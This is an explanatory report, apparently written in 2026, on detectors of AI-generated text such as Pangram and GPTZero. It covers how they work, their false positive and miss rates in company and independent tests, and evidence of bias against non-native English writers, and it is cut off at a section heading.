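# Should imperfect detectors of AI-generated text be discouraged?

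## What do AI-text detectors do, and what is in dispute?

An AI-text detector is a program that classifies a piece of writing as the work of a person, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word), or both. The best-known detectors are commercial products. Turnitin, which universities already paid for plagiarism checks, added one in 2023, and GPTZero also sells largely to schools. Teachers also use Pangram, made by a small company in Brooklyn, as do publishers, conference organisers and readers who suspect a columnist of using AI. Its monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026).

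The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* observed that by May 2026 almost every prominent accusation of passing off AI prose as one's own had started with a result from the detector Pangram. A large publisher pulled a horror novel days before its American release, partly because of a Pangram result. Others have used Pangram to argue that chatbots wrote prize-winning short stories and long stretches of an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV.

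All detectors make mistakes, including Pangram, as its makers acknowledge. Some people think these mistakes mislead users so badly that detectors should be abandoned, or at least no longer relied on. Others think the better detectors are accurate enough to be useful if users know how to interpret the results. Much of the dispute concerns a few statistics that sound alike but measure different things.

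### Two kinds of error

A flag is a detector's classification of a text, or part of it, as AI-generated. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it classifies as human-written. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly, so it combines both kinds of error in one figure.

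Suppose an editor has 1,000 texts, of which people wrote 900 and a language model wrote 100, and runs them through three programs.

| Program | Human texts flagged (of 900) | AI texts passed as human (of 100) | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious detector | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Eager detector | 50 | 0 | 95% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Program that answers "human" every time | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0% | 100% |

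The two detectors are equally accurate, but a writer would much rather be checked by the cautious one. It misses half the AI texts but never wrongly flags a person, while the eager one wrongly flags fifty. The last program flags nothing and is still 90% accurate, because 90% of the texts are human-written.

Real products have differed in this way. Pangram's first technical report, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), reported that GPTZero missed about 10% of AI-generated texts, while Originality wrongly flagged about 9% of human texts. These measurements are old, and Pangram competes with both companies.

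In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objected that some case studies on Pangram's website report only false negatives and others only false positives. Either figure alone is nearly worthless, since a program can get a perfect score on one by giving the same answer to everything. The objection is fair to those case studies but less fair to the company's model cards, the documents that describe each release. The card for *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists both rates, broken down by type of writing.

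A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the best setting depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram's co-founder Bradley Emi (2025) argued that accusing an honest student is far worse than missing an occasional cheat, whereas in cancer screening a missed case is the worse error. Pangram therefore tunes its detector to limit false positives. According to the company's own figures in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the July 2026 version flags about one human text in 24,000 and misses about one AI text in 300.

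### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. *How does Pangram work?* (Annamieka Aerts, 2026) gives the example of "I'm going to take my dog for a", after which "walk" gets a high probability and "harbinger" a tiny one. The first generation of detectors ran a finished text through a language model, noted how probable each word was given the words before it, and flagged the text if its words were, on the whole, highly probable.

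The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has N words and the model gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is 2 if the model gave every word a probability of one half, and 50 if it gave every word a probability of one fiftieth. Text with low perplexity is predictable, and these detectors treated predictable text as machine-written. DetectGPT, a more sophisticated variant from 2023, made many small random changes to a passage and checked whether they lowered its probability. They tend to do so when a machine wrote the passage, because machine text is already near a local peak in probability. DetectGPT performed so badly in Pangram's 2024 comparison that the company left it out of most of the results.

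People write predictable prose too. Form letters and lab reports follow conventions, and a careful writer's plain vocabulary may also be easy for a language model to predict. The problem is worst for famous texts. Perplexity detectors are notorious for classifying the Bible and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. Aerts explains that language models are trained on such documents thousands of times, so they can easily predict each next word, and a perplexity detector therefore classifies the text as AI-written. AI-generated text can also easily escape these detectors, because replacing some common words with rarer synonyms raises its perplexity. Aerts works for a company that competes with these tools, but the explanation doesn't depend on trusting Aerts.

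Much of the distrust of detectors dates from around 2023. A widely cited paper that year tested 14 tools and called them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. The detector Pangram was not among them. In *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, a post on Pangram's own site, Roitman (2025) argued that this verdict no longer fits the tools people use. The argument is right on the narrow point of how the tools work.

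### Detectors that learn from examples

Pangram is a classifier, a neural network trained on a very large number of texts labeled as human or AI until its predictions matched the labels. It does not measure how likely each word is. What it learns depends heavily on the examples, and its developers have put most of their ingenuity into choosing them.

For each human document in its training collection, Pangram has a language model write a counterpart with the same topic, length and tone. The network then learns to tell the two apart. The pairing is meant to stop the network from relying on unrelated differences. If the human examples were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI examples mostly essays, the network could do well by recognising essays, and it would then mistake students' own essays for AI text. Emi describes a similar problem from Pangram's early days. In a collection of Wikipedia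 articles, the human versions had phonetic spellings of names in an odd format, and the network learned to rely on that format. It did very well on other articles from the same collection but badly on Wikipedia articles that staff had gathered by hand.

According to Emi, training on pairs of this sort takes a classifier to around 99%, which is a poor result for a university scanning 100,000 essays. To improve on it, the company runs the detector over huge collections of human writing from the internet and looks for the hardest cases, where a person happens to write much like a language model. It has a language model produce AI counterparts of those texts and adds the new pairs to the training data. Emi credits this step with most of the fall in false positives. The training procedure also penalises a mistake on a human text far more heavily than a mistake on an AI text. Before a release,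 the new version must class the Declaration of Independence and some well-known lines of literature as human. If it fails on any of them, the company holds the release back.

More recent versions are also meant to recognise text that a person drafted and a language model then altered. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Interpreting Pangram* that the company has a language model make partial edits to human documents and adds the results to the training data. Ronacher, a programmer, also notes that people who write with an AI assistant often see a score of 100% on posts they consider their own. The detector responds to the prose and has no information about whose ideas it expresses. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests separately for who wrote the prose and whose ideas it expresses, but it did not score Pangram 4.1 on human ideas in AI prose.

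With this kind of training, nobody can inspect the network and see why it flagged a particular passage. *Stylometric Summer?* (2026), an essay by a philosopher who builds a rival open-source tool, objects that the features the network has learned are not ones a person would name, and that a different model writes the explanatory notes beside a Pangram result afterwards. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the page a student copied from, a detector has no source to show.

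### What the AI score measures

Pangram's results come with a large percentage, and it is easy to take this for the probability that a machine wrote the text. It is something else. The organisers of a track for opinion papers at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, set out the procedure when they screened submissions with Pangram 3.3.2. The program cuts a document into text windows, stretches of about 250 to 350 words. It gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The AI score is then

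AI score = 100 × (flagged windows ÷ all windows)

If a 3,000-word essay has ten windows and the detector flags seven, its AI score is 70%. The score is the share of windows flagged, not the probability that the student cheated. It also isn't the share of words that AI wrote, because the detector can flag a window when only part of it is AI text. The company's chief executive, Max Spero (2025), likewise warns in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* that a 99% result for a single segment expresses confidence that AI produced some of the segment, not all of it.

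A detector's results depend a good deal on the size of the windows of text it scores. When the NeurIPS organisers tested ten position papers written by ChatGPT, the average AI score was 100% with the usual windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with windows of about 50. Among the real submissions, 42.7% scored 90% or more with the usual windows, but only 12.7% of the same submissions did with 100-word windows. Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely, but they give the detector less text to judge from, so it misses more.

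Researchers also calculate the score differently. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) applies the same formula to whole books but counts every window labeled anything other than human, so lightly assisted passages weigh as much as generated ones. Percentages from the same product may therefore not be comparable.

Pangram 4, released in July 2026, analyzes text at a finer scale. According to its model card, discussed in Utomo's *Pangram 4* (2026), it uses overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The program estimates whether each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, averages the estimates where windows overlap, and smooths the result into runs of roughly two sentences or more. It then reports the fraction of the document's characters in each category. The overall verdict is AI if at least 80% of the characters count as AI-generated,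 human if at least 90% count as human, and mixed otherwise. The percentages are still shares of the document, not probabilities. A separate label rates confidence as high, medium or low, but according to the model card this is not a calibrated probability either, so a "high" label does not mean that the verdict is right in any particular proportion of cases.

Even when a detector divides text into smaller segments, a sentence's label can depend on the text around it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) tested Pangram 4.1 in November 2026 and found that identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. It also tested a published article that openly reproduces passages from ChatGPT, and Pangram included some of those passages in segments it labelled human with high confidence. These few trials can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat a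 single sentence's label as a finding about that sentence.

### What "discouraging" a detector could mean

People who want to discourage detectors may have quite different things in mind:

- A developer could decline to release a detector or take it down, as OpenAI did with its own classifier in July 2023.
- A university or a publisher could ban detectors among its staff.
- A body with some authority could advise against them and leave the choice to the user. Pangram already does this for certain inputs: Emi recommends against scanning bullet lists, one-sentence answers, mathematics and template writing.
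- Users could limit detectors to aggregate statistics. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) uses Pangram to study the press as a whole.
- An institution could allow detectors and forbid anyone to treat a flag as the sole evidence against a writer.
- A developer could release the detector and qualify its results, by stating on the screen what the score means and how often it is wrong.

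These proposals need very different amounts of support. Keeping a good detector off the market means giving up its harmless uses along with its harmful ones, so the case for it has to justify losing both. The rule against using a flag as sole evidence needs only the premise that a flag can be wrong. Masrour and colleagues concede this in Pangram's model card, where they write that errors may cause reputational damage and emotional trauma. Someone could therefore think Pangram is the best detector and still want that rule in every student handbook.

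Bender, the sharpest of these critics, wrote her post after a public accusation against the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African writing. She argues that detection software easily looks like a solution without being one, and she would have preferred watermarking, a hidden signal that AI companies build into their models' output. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, also criticizes the confidence people place in detectors' verdicts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks detectors are suited to aggregate work, where a few wrong flags barely change the total and nobody is accused. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, an outlet that covers digital deception, similarly told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is "probably a pretty solid tool" at scale but that its use in individual cases is extremely worrying.

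On the other side, Spero defends Pangram in public, often by name and in reply to individual accusers, and some users vocally defend it too. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, regards passing off AI writing as one's own as a kind of fraud, which the tool exposes. VeryFinePrint (2026), in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, has a more practical reason to support it. VeryFinePrint moderates a small romance-book community that is struggling with unlabelled AI novels, and uses Pangram to decide which books to look at first.

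## How often are current detectors wrong?

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without help from AI. Pangram's false positive rate was far below 1% in most recent independent tests. It catches almost everything that a language model writes from an ordinary prompt, but it missed about 10% in a test where the models imitated particular authors. Detectors also flag a large share of human drafts that a model has rewritten, and people disagree about whether those flags are mistakes.

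Detectors were much less accurate in 2023. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) tested 14 tools, but its results are now mostly of historical interest. So are those of another 2023 test, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers of English. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) repeats that result but warns that it may not hold for current systems. On 25 August 2026, Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* described scientists and publishers trying out a new generation of detectors. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) drew on Nature's report in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Zhang added that most of the impressive figures come from the companies that make the detectors and that there are too few outside evaluations.

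### What the companies report

Pangram has published many false positive rates, and the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest. Each rate applies to a particular version of the detector and kind of text, but people quote them interchangeably. The company does little to prevent this. Utomo noticed that Pangram's website gives 1 in 10,000 in one place and 1 in 24,000 in another.

| False positive rate | Version | Human texts |
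|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | First model, February 2024 | Part of a set of almost 2,000 documents, in ten categories of writing |
| About 0.01% | March 2025 | All types together |
| 0.004% | March 2025 | Academic essays |
| 0.23% | March 2025 | Recipes |
| 0.02% | Pangram 3.3, May 2026 | 62,971 pieces of academic writing in English |
| 0.49% | Pangram 3.3, May 2026 | 12,769 poems |
| 0.0041% | Pangram 4, July 2026 | 1,000,000 samples of English web text |

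The 0.19% comes from Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection*. The whole test set had fewer than 2,000 documents, so that rate represents at most three wrongly flagged texts. The Pangram 4 figure comes from a million samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* gives its 95% confidence interval as 0.0032% to 0.0050%.

The error rate depends more on the type of text than on the detector's version. Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged poems about 25 times as often as academic writing. Emi says that poems and recipes are hard because they are short, often lack complete sentences and are rarer online, so the detector has seen fewer of them. The rate for poems was 0.05% in Emi's 2025 list and 0.49% on the 2026 model card. Either the detector got worse at poetry or the company tested it on harder poems, but the published figures don't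 show which. Rates have fallen in other areas, such as news in several languages, where Pangram reports a drop from 0.07% in version 3.1 to 0.03% in version 3.3.

Emi also collected the false positive rates that competitors claimed in March 2025. Turnitin reported 0.51% on academic writing, GPTZero 1% and Copyleaks 0.2%. Pangram's staff ran GPTZero on their own documents and got 2.01%. Emi gives the example of a university that receives 100,000 papers a year, where Turnitin's rate would produce about 500 false flags and Pangram's four. The gap is probably real, but the comparison comes from a Turnitin competitor, and the two companies measured their rates on different essays.

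The Pangram 3.3 card lists the share of AI text that the detector misses as 0.00% for academic writing, 0.23% for creative writing and 1.50% for a random sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. All these rates apply to the kinds of input that the company considers suitable. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the card for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists and warns that PDF files can introduce errors. The headline rate therefore doesn't cover a thesis uploaded as a PDF with its bibliography.

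### What outside tests found

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. They had four language models write a counterpart to each passage, similar in length and content. Then they ran all the texts through the detectors Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

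One of the study's measures is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Pangram achieved at least 99.79% for every combination of genre and language model, and GPTZero at least 96%. RoBERTa did worse than guessing on news articles from all four models. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago summary of the study, reports that open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text.

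Their other main idea is a policy cap. The user decides what share of human texts may be flagged, say 0.5%, and raises each detector's threshold until it stays under that cap on the test passages. Detectors are then compared by how much AI text they still catch. Across all 1,992 human passages, a 0.5% cap allows nine false flags. Pangram was the only detector that met the cap without sacrificing accuracy. OriginalityAI came second, and RoBERTa became useless.

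Jabarian and Imas could adjust the thresholds because they knew which passages were human. A school doesn't know which of its essays are human, so the results under the cap are a detector's best performance, which may be better than what a customer gets. This hardly matters for Pangram, whose errors on medium and long passages were close to zero with fixed thresholds too. Its error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1%, except on restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests*. Unlike GPTZero and OriginalityAI, Pangram also did well on passages of under 50 words. Emi is more cautious and recommends a couple of hundred words.

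Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested newer versions in June 2026, all at their default settings. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before 2022 and split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, or about one fiction passage in ten. Epoch also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from ordinary requests, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram caught all of them, GPTZero missed two and Originality missed one.

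The largest outside check of false positives comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026. To measure detector errors, the study ran detectors on 20,100 pages from before language models were in common use. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of them, about 0.01%. An open model that Pangram's researchers released, which anyone can run for free, flagged 1,593, or about 8%. "Tested with Pangram" can therefore mean either of two tools whose false positive rates differ by a factor of about 800. The study used the open model for most of its work and corrected the totals for the model's errors, but a teacher can't make that kind of correction for a single essay.

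Two smaller results provide weaker support for the same conclusion. The blogger Andrew Wheeler cites an independent check of old legal briefs in which Pangram flagged one in 800. In November 2026, *Frontier models need only one text* reported that Pangram 4.1 had no false positives but missed 3.3% of the documents that were entirely AI-generated, about ten times the miss rate that the company gives for Pangram 4.

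In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used GPTZero to classify the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 application deadline, so the essays from the first three years are almost certainly free of it. GPTZero labels each document "AI written", "human" or "mixed". When the researchers counted only high-confidence "AI written" verdicts, GPTZero flagged virtually none of the early essays. When they also counted "mixed" verdicts, the error rate on those essays was much higher.

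This problem did not appear in Epoch's test, where neither Pangram nor GPTZero returned a "mixed" verdict on any of the 495 human passages. But those passages were published work by experienced authors, while the applicants were mostly not professional writers. A university that reads "GPTZero has a false positive rate below 1%" and then investigates every "mixed" essay is relying on a figure that doesn't cover "mixed" verdicts.

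Free detectors remain unreliable. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) tested 15 open detectors and no commercial ones. Twelve wrongly flagged at least 15% of the texts in at least one of three collections of human writing. The other three avoided this but missed a great deal of AI text. No detector scored above 80% on both human and AI text.

Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, and colleagues took a paper on commercial detectors to the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. They call the detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". The university's announcement of the paper, *Watching the detectors* (2026), includes no product names or error rates, so their conclusion is hard to compare with the results above. They may have tested weaker products than Pangram,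 or text altered to avoid detection. Either would be compatible with what Epoch found.

Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, ran the novel through Pangram in blocks and reported that 44% of it was classified as AI. If Pangram flagged old novels at anything like that rate, it would have flagged hundreds of the 1,000 novel excerpts that Jabarian and Imas gave it, but it flagged almost none. Until someone repeats Brinsa's scan, it is weak evidence of a general error rate. Brinsa makes the more modest point that a detector can have excellent statistics and still be badly wrong about one text, which is correct.

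### How much does a clean result prove?

Several of these tests found no false positives, but that doesn't prove the detector never makes them, because a small test can easily miss a rare error. There is a simple way to calculate how rare the error has to be.

Suppose the detector's true false positive rate is p, and it checks n human texts that have nothing to do with one another. The chance that it flags none of them is

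(1 − p)^n

which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would be a piece of luck that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they treat 3/n as the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible.

The rule gives quite different answers for tests with the same 0% result. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram on 200 human texts before using it to look for AI-generated pages among the sources that chatbots cite. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 3.2 on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram itself reports 0% on 25,996 student essays.

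| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Flags | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Pangram's student essays | 25,996 | 0 | 0.01% |

A false positive rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 false flags at a university with 100,000 papers. Pangram's rate is probably lower, but the test of 200 texts can't rule out 1.5%. Supporting the company's claim of 1 in 24,000 would take about 72,000 texts with no false flags, and none of the outside tests is close to that size. The largest, the web study, had two flags in 20,100 pages, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.001% to 0.036%. That interval includes both the company's 0.0041% and a rate eight times as high.

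The rule assumes that the texts are independent, and often they aren't. Epoch acknowledges that it took five passages from each author. If Pangram tended to flag either all of a writer's passages or none, the test would in effect have had 99 independent cases instead of 495, and the limit would be 3%. The rule also covers only the kind of text in the sample, so results from 26,000 student essays provide almost no evidence about how often a detector is wrong on poems.

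### Bender's objections

Bender complains that Pangram's case studies report only one kind of error, and also objects to the result for student essays. Pangram reports no false positives on 25,996 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of persuasive essays by secondary school students. Bender finds this "especially suspect". In research on language technology, a perfect score usually means that something is wrong with the test. A common cause is that some of the test texts were also in the training data, so the program was in effect trained on the answers.

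The one-sided reporting is easy to check because outside testers measured both how often detectors flag human text and how often they miss AI text. Jabarian and Imas found both rates close to zero, and Epoch found no errors of either kind with ordinary prompts. A detector that merely favored the label "human" would have missed a lot of AI text in those tests. Any threshold trades one error against the other, but one detector can still be better than another on both, as Pangram was better than Originality in Epoch's test.

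The objection does expose a gap in the evidence on how often detectors miss AI-generated text. One of the case studies that Bender criticizes reports that Pangram 4 labelled 997 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.1 Pro as fully AI-generated. But when Epoch tested an earlier version of Pangram on texts by the same model, it missed 20% of those imitating a particular author.

The worry about training data is harder to dismiss. Stowe and Patil used a sample of 5,000 PERSUADE essays, and several free detectors also scored 100% on it, to the nearest percent. One of them, Binoculars, is a perplexity detector with no labeled training examples, so a detector can get this score without having memorised the essays. But the score is also less impressive than it sounds, because these essays seem easy to recognise as human. Binoculars achieved it while catching only half of the AI text in the same study.

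The company's documents give some support to Bender. Masrour and colleagues warn on the Pangram 3.3 card that a developer can easily train on a public benchmark once it is released. They also distinguish tests on text from the same sources as the training data from harder tests on new sources, but their table of false positive rates doesn't mark which rows are which. The million web samples behind the 1-in-24,000 figure raise a similar question, because Pangram's hardest training examples come from very large web collections, and FineWeb is one such collection. The company says it keeps its test texts out of training, but the detector will still do better on text from familiar sources than on text from new ones.

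Outside tests can have this problem too. Jabarian and Imas used public datasets, and Epoch used the archives of well-known writers. Pangram could have trained on any of them. The most useful evidence comes from human text that was never online, and the admissions essays in Isley's study are probably the best example. Applicants sent them privately to one university, so no detector company could have collected them from the web. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the early ones as AI-written, and the researchers got qualitatively similar results when they repeated their main analysis with Pangram. Overlap could make a rate like 1 in 24,000 too optimistic, but it can't explain Pangram's good overall results or why detectors catch AI text that a tester generated for the test.

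Bender's remaining objection is right. The only evidence in Pangram's case study "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction" was Pangram's own scores on the stories. Nobody knew independently how the writers had produced them, so the scores are not evidence of whether the detector is accurate.

After arguing with Pangram's chief executive on social media, Tim Requarth, who wrote *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, went back to the technical literature, called independent computer scientists and corrected the article. Requarth now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on text that came entirely from a major language model, even short text, but is still somewhat skeptical that the rates companies report hold up in real use.

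### AI text that gets through

The low miss rates above are for text from language models that were not told to imitate a particular author. For its second set of AI texts, Epoch told the same three models to imitate a specific author. Pangram missed 30 of these 297 passages (about 10%), GPTZero missed 32 (about 11%), and Originality missed 53 (about 18%).

Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three. Pangram missed 1% of the imitated fiction, 4% of the blog posts and 25% of the scientific passages, including 16 of the 33 (48%) written by Gemini. Epoch counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss because a model had written every word. If "mixed" counted as a catch, Pangram's overall miss rate would fall from 10% to 6%. The samples for each model and genre are small, so the 48% for Gemini could easily be 30% or 65% in a larger test. The general pattern is solid, though. A detector that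 catches every AI story written from a plain request can miss a quarter of AI scientific prose when the user has put in more effort.

Humanizers, which are programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors will pass it, have produced wildly different results:

- Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram's miss rate stayed low against one humanizer, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI were vulnerable to it.
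- *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* gives a table in which GPTZero's catch rate fell from 95.6% on plain AI text to 34.5% on humanized text. An older Pangram model fell from 100% to 73%, and a later one from 100% to 94%.
- Karr and colleagues put AI-written and AI-rewritten abstracts through one humanizer in 2026. Afterwards both Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero missed more than 96% of them.
- For Pangram 4, the company reports a catch rate of 98.83% across 13 humanizers, according to The Decoder.

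Some of the spread comes from testing different versions and humanizers. The abstracts in Karr's study were also short, about 180 words on average before humanizing, which gives a detector little text to work with. The researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still said the same thing, so some may have been too garbled for anyone to submit. Nobody has yet published an outside test of Pangram 4 on the humanizer that defeated version 3.2, and the 98.83% the company claims covers only the 13 humanizers it chose.

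Miss rates also go out of date faster than false positive rates, because a new language model may write in a way the detector wasn't trained to recognize, while human writing from 2015 doesn't change. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for a few weeks, and released version 3.3 partly to fix this. Jabarian and Imas expected this kind of arms race and recommended regular public audits of detectors, similar to bank stress tests.

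### Human drafts that a model has edited

Unlike the texts discussed so far, many real documents have no clear right answer, because a person wrote them and then asked a chatbot to improve them. Karr and colleagues studied this case with abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write three new versions of each. For the lightest version, the model was given only the abstract and rewrote it to improve the prose. For the second, it was also given the article. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The table shows the share of abstracts that each detector flagged, for papers from 2013 to 2015.

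| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Model rewrites the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Model rewrites the abstract with the article at hand | 80% | 45% |
| Model writes a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

For papers from 2023 to 2025, the detectors flagged the lightest rewrites even more often: 80% for Pangram and 49% for GPTZero.

Whether 64% is a good result depends on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know whether a language model chose the wording, Pangram correctly flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and missed 36%. If the user wants to know whether the author did the intellectual work, all the rewritten abstracts count as human, and Pangram wrongly flagged 64% of them. Karr and colleagues calculate the error rate both ways from the same scores. A detector's developer will naturally choose the first reading, and a student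 who used a chatbot to tidy up an essay will choose the second. Better software can't settle which reading is right, because that depends on what the school or journal allows.

The title *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* is stronger than the study's evidence supports. The "light" rewrites may not have been light, because the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes and didn't restrict the model to grammar. The study has no data on writers who only accept a few corrected commas, which is quite different. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that they tested published abstracts rather than student work.

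The researchers also ran the unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025 through the detectors. Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%, with large differences between subjects. For example, Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts. The researchers rightly decline to call these false positives, since nobody knows which authors used AI. They suggest that detectors react to long words and academic vocabulary, which would make theology look more like AI. If that were the main reason, Pangram should have flagged some theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. It flagged none of 74, which by the rule of three makes a false positive rate above 4% unlikely. Most of the 27% is therefore probably real AI use, unless theologians' own style has since moved toward that of chatbots.

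Zhang relates a case from Nature's report in which Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, wrote an article, had an AI tool polish it and then edited it again by hand. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI. Pangram 4, which is supposed to be better at recognising mixed authorship, scored it 96%.

Jabarian and Imas had proposed that a school that wants to permit grammar help could set a strict cap on false positives, which would raise the threshold enough to let most lightly edited essays through. Karr's figures suggest that this wouldn't work well with Pangram. Raising its threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of lightly rewritten recent abstracts that it flagged only from 85% to 80%. With GPTZero, the share went from 49% to 48%. Most of the rewritten texts scored far above or below the threshold, so moving it changed little.

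## Do the errors fall more heavily on some writers?

A false positive rate is an average over many writers. A detector that wrongly flags one text in a thousand might make its mistakes evenly across writers, mostly on people who learned English as a second language, or mostly on a few people whose prose resembles a chatbot's. In 2023 the mistakes fell very heavily on non-native speakers. Newer tests find smaller gaps between groups, and Pangram reports none in its own test on American school essays. But these tests leave out many of the writers who have complained, and they weren't designed to find individuals whose writing is repeatedly misclassified.

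### The 2023 finding

People still quote the figure from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

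Liang and colleagues traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, which many early detectors relied on. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler constructions, which makes each word easier to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell to about 12%, so the detectors were more likely to classify the essays as human after a chatbot had altered them. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. Unlike the first result, this one is open to the objection that the flags were arguably correct, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays.

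TOEFL candidates and American eighth-graders differ in age, task and preparation as well as first language, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of first language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Russian, argues that researchers usually look for the source of unfairness in writers' attributes, when part of the gap may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes. If detectors give higher scores to tightly prescribed writing, they will flag exam essays more often, whoever writes them. This explanation would not make exam candidates any better off, but it would call for a different remedy.

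Three of the seven detectors, GPTZero, Originality and ZeroGPT, are still on the market. OpenAI withdrew a fourth, its own classifier, later in 2023. The remaining three have changed a great deal, and GPTZero flagged none of the human text in Epoch AI's 2026 test, although that text was written by established authors. The 61.3% figure does not cover Pangram, which released its first model in 2024.

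People on both sides get this history wrong. Anh Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, uses the 61% figure to advise British universities on the detectors they have now. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, calls the claim of bias "ludicrous" in 2026, arguing in part that neither Pangram nor GPTZero existed when Liang and colleagues did their work. GPTZero did exist, and it was one of the seven detectors they tested.

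### Newer tests by group

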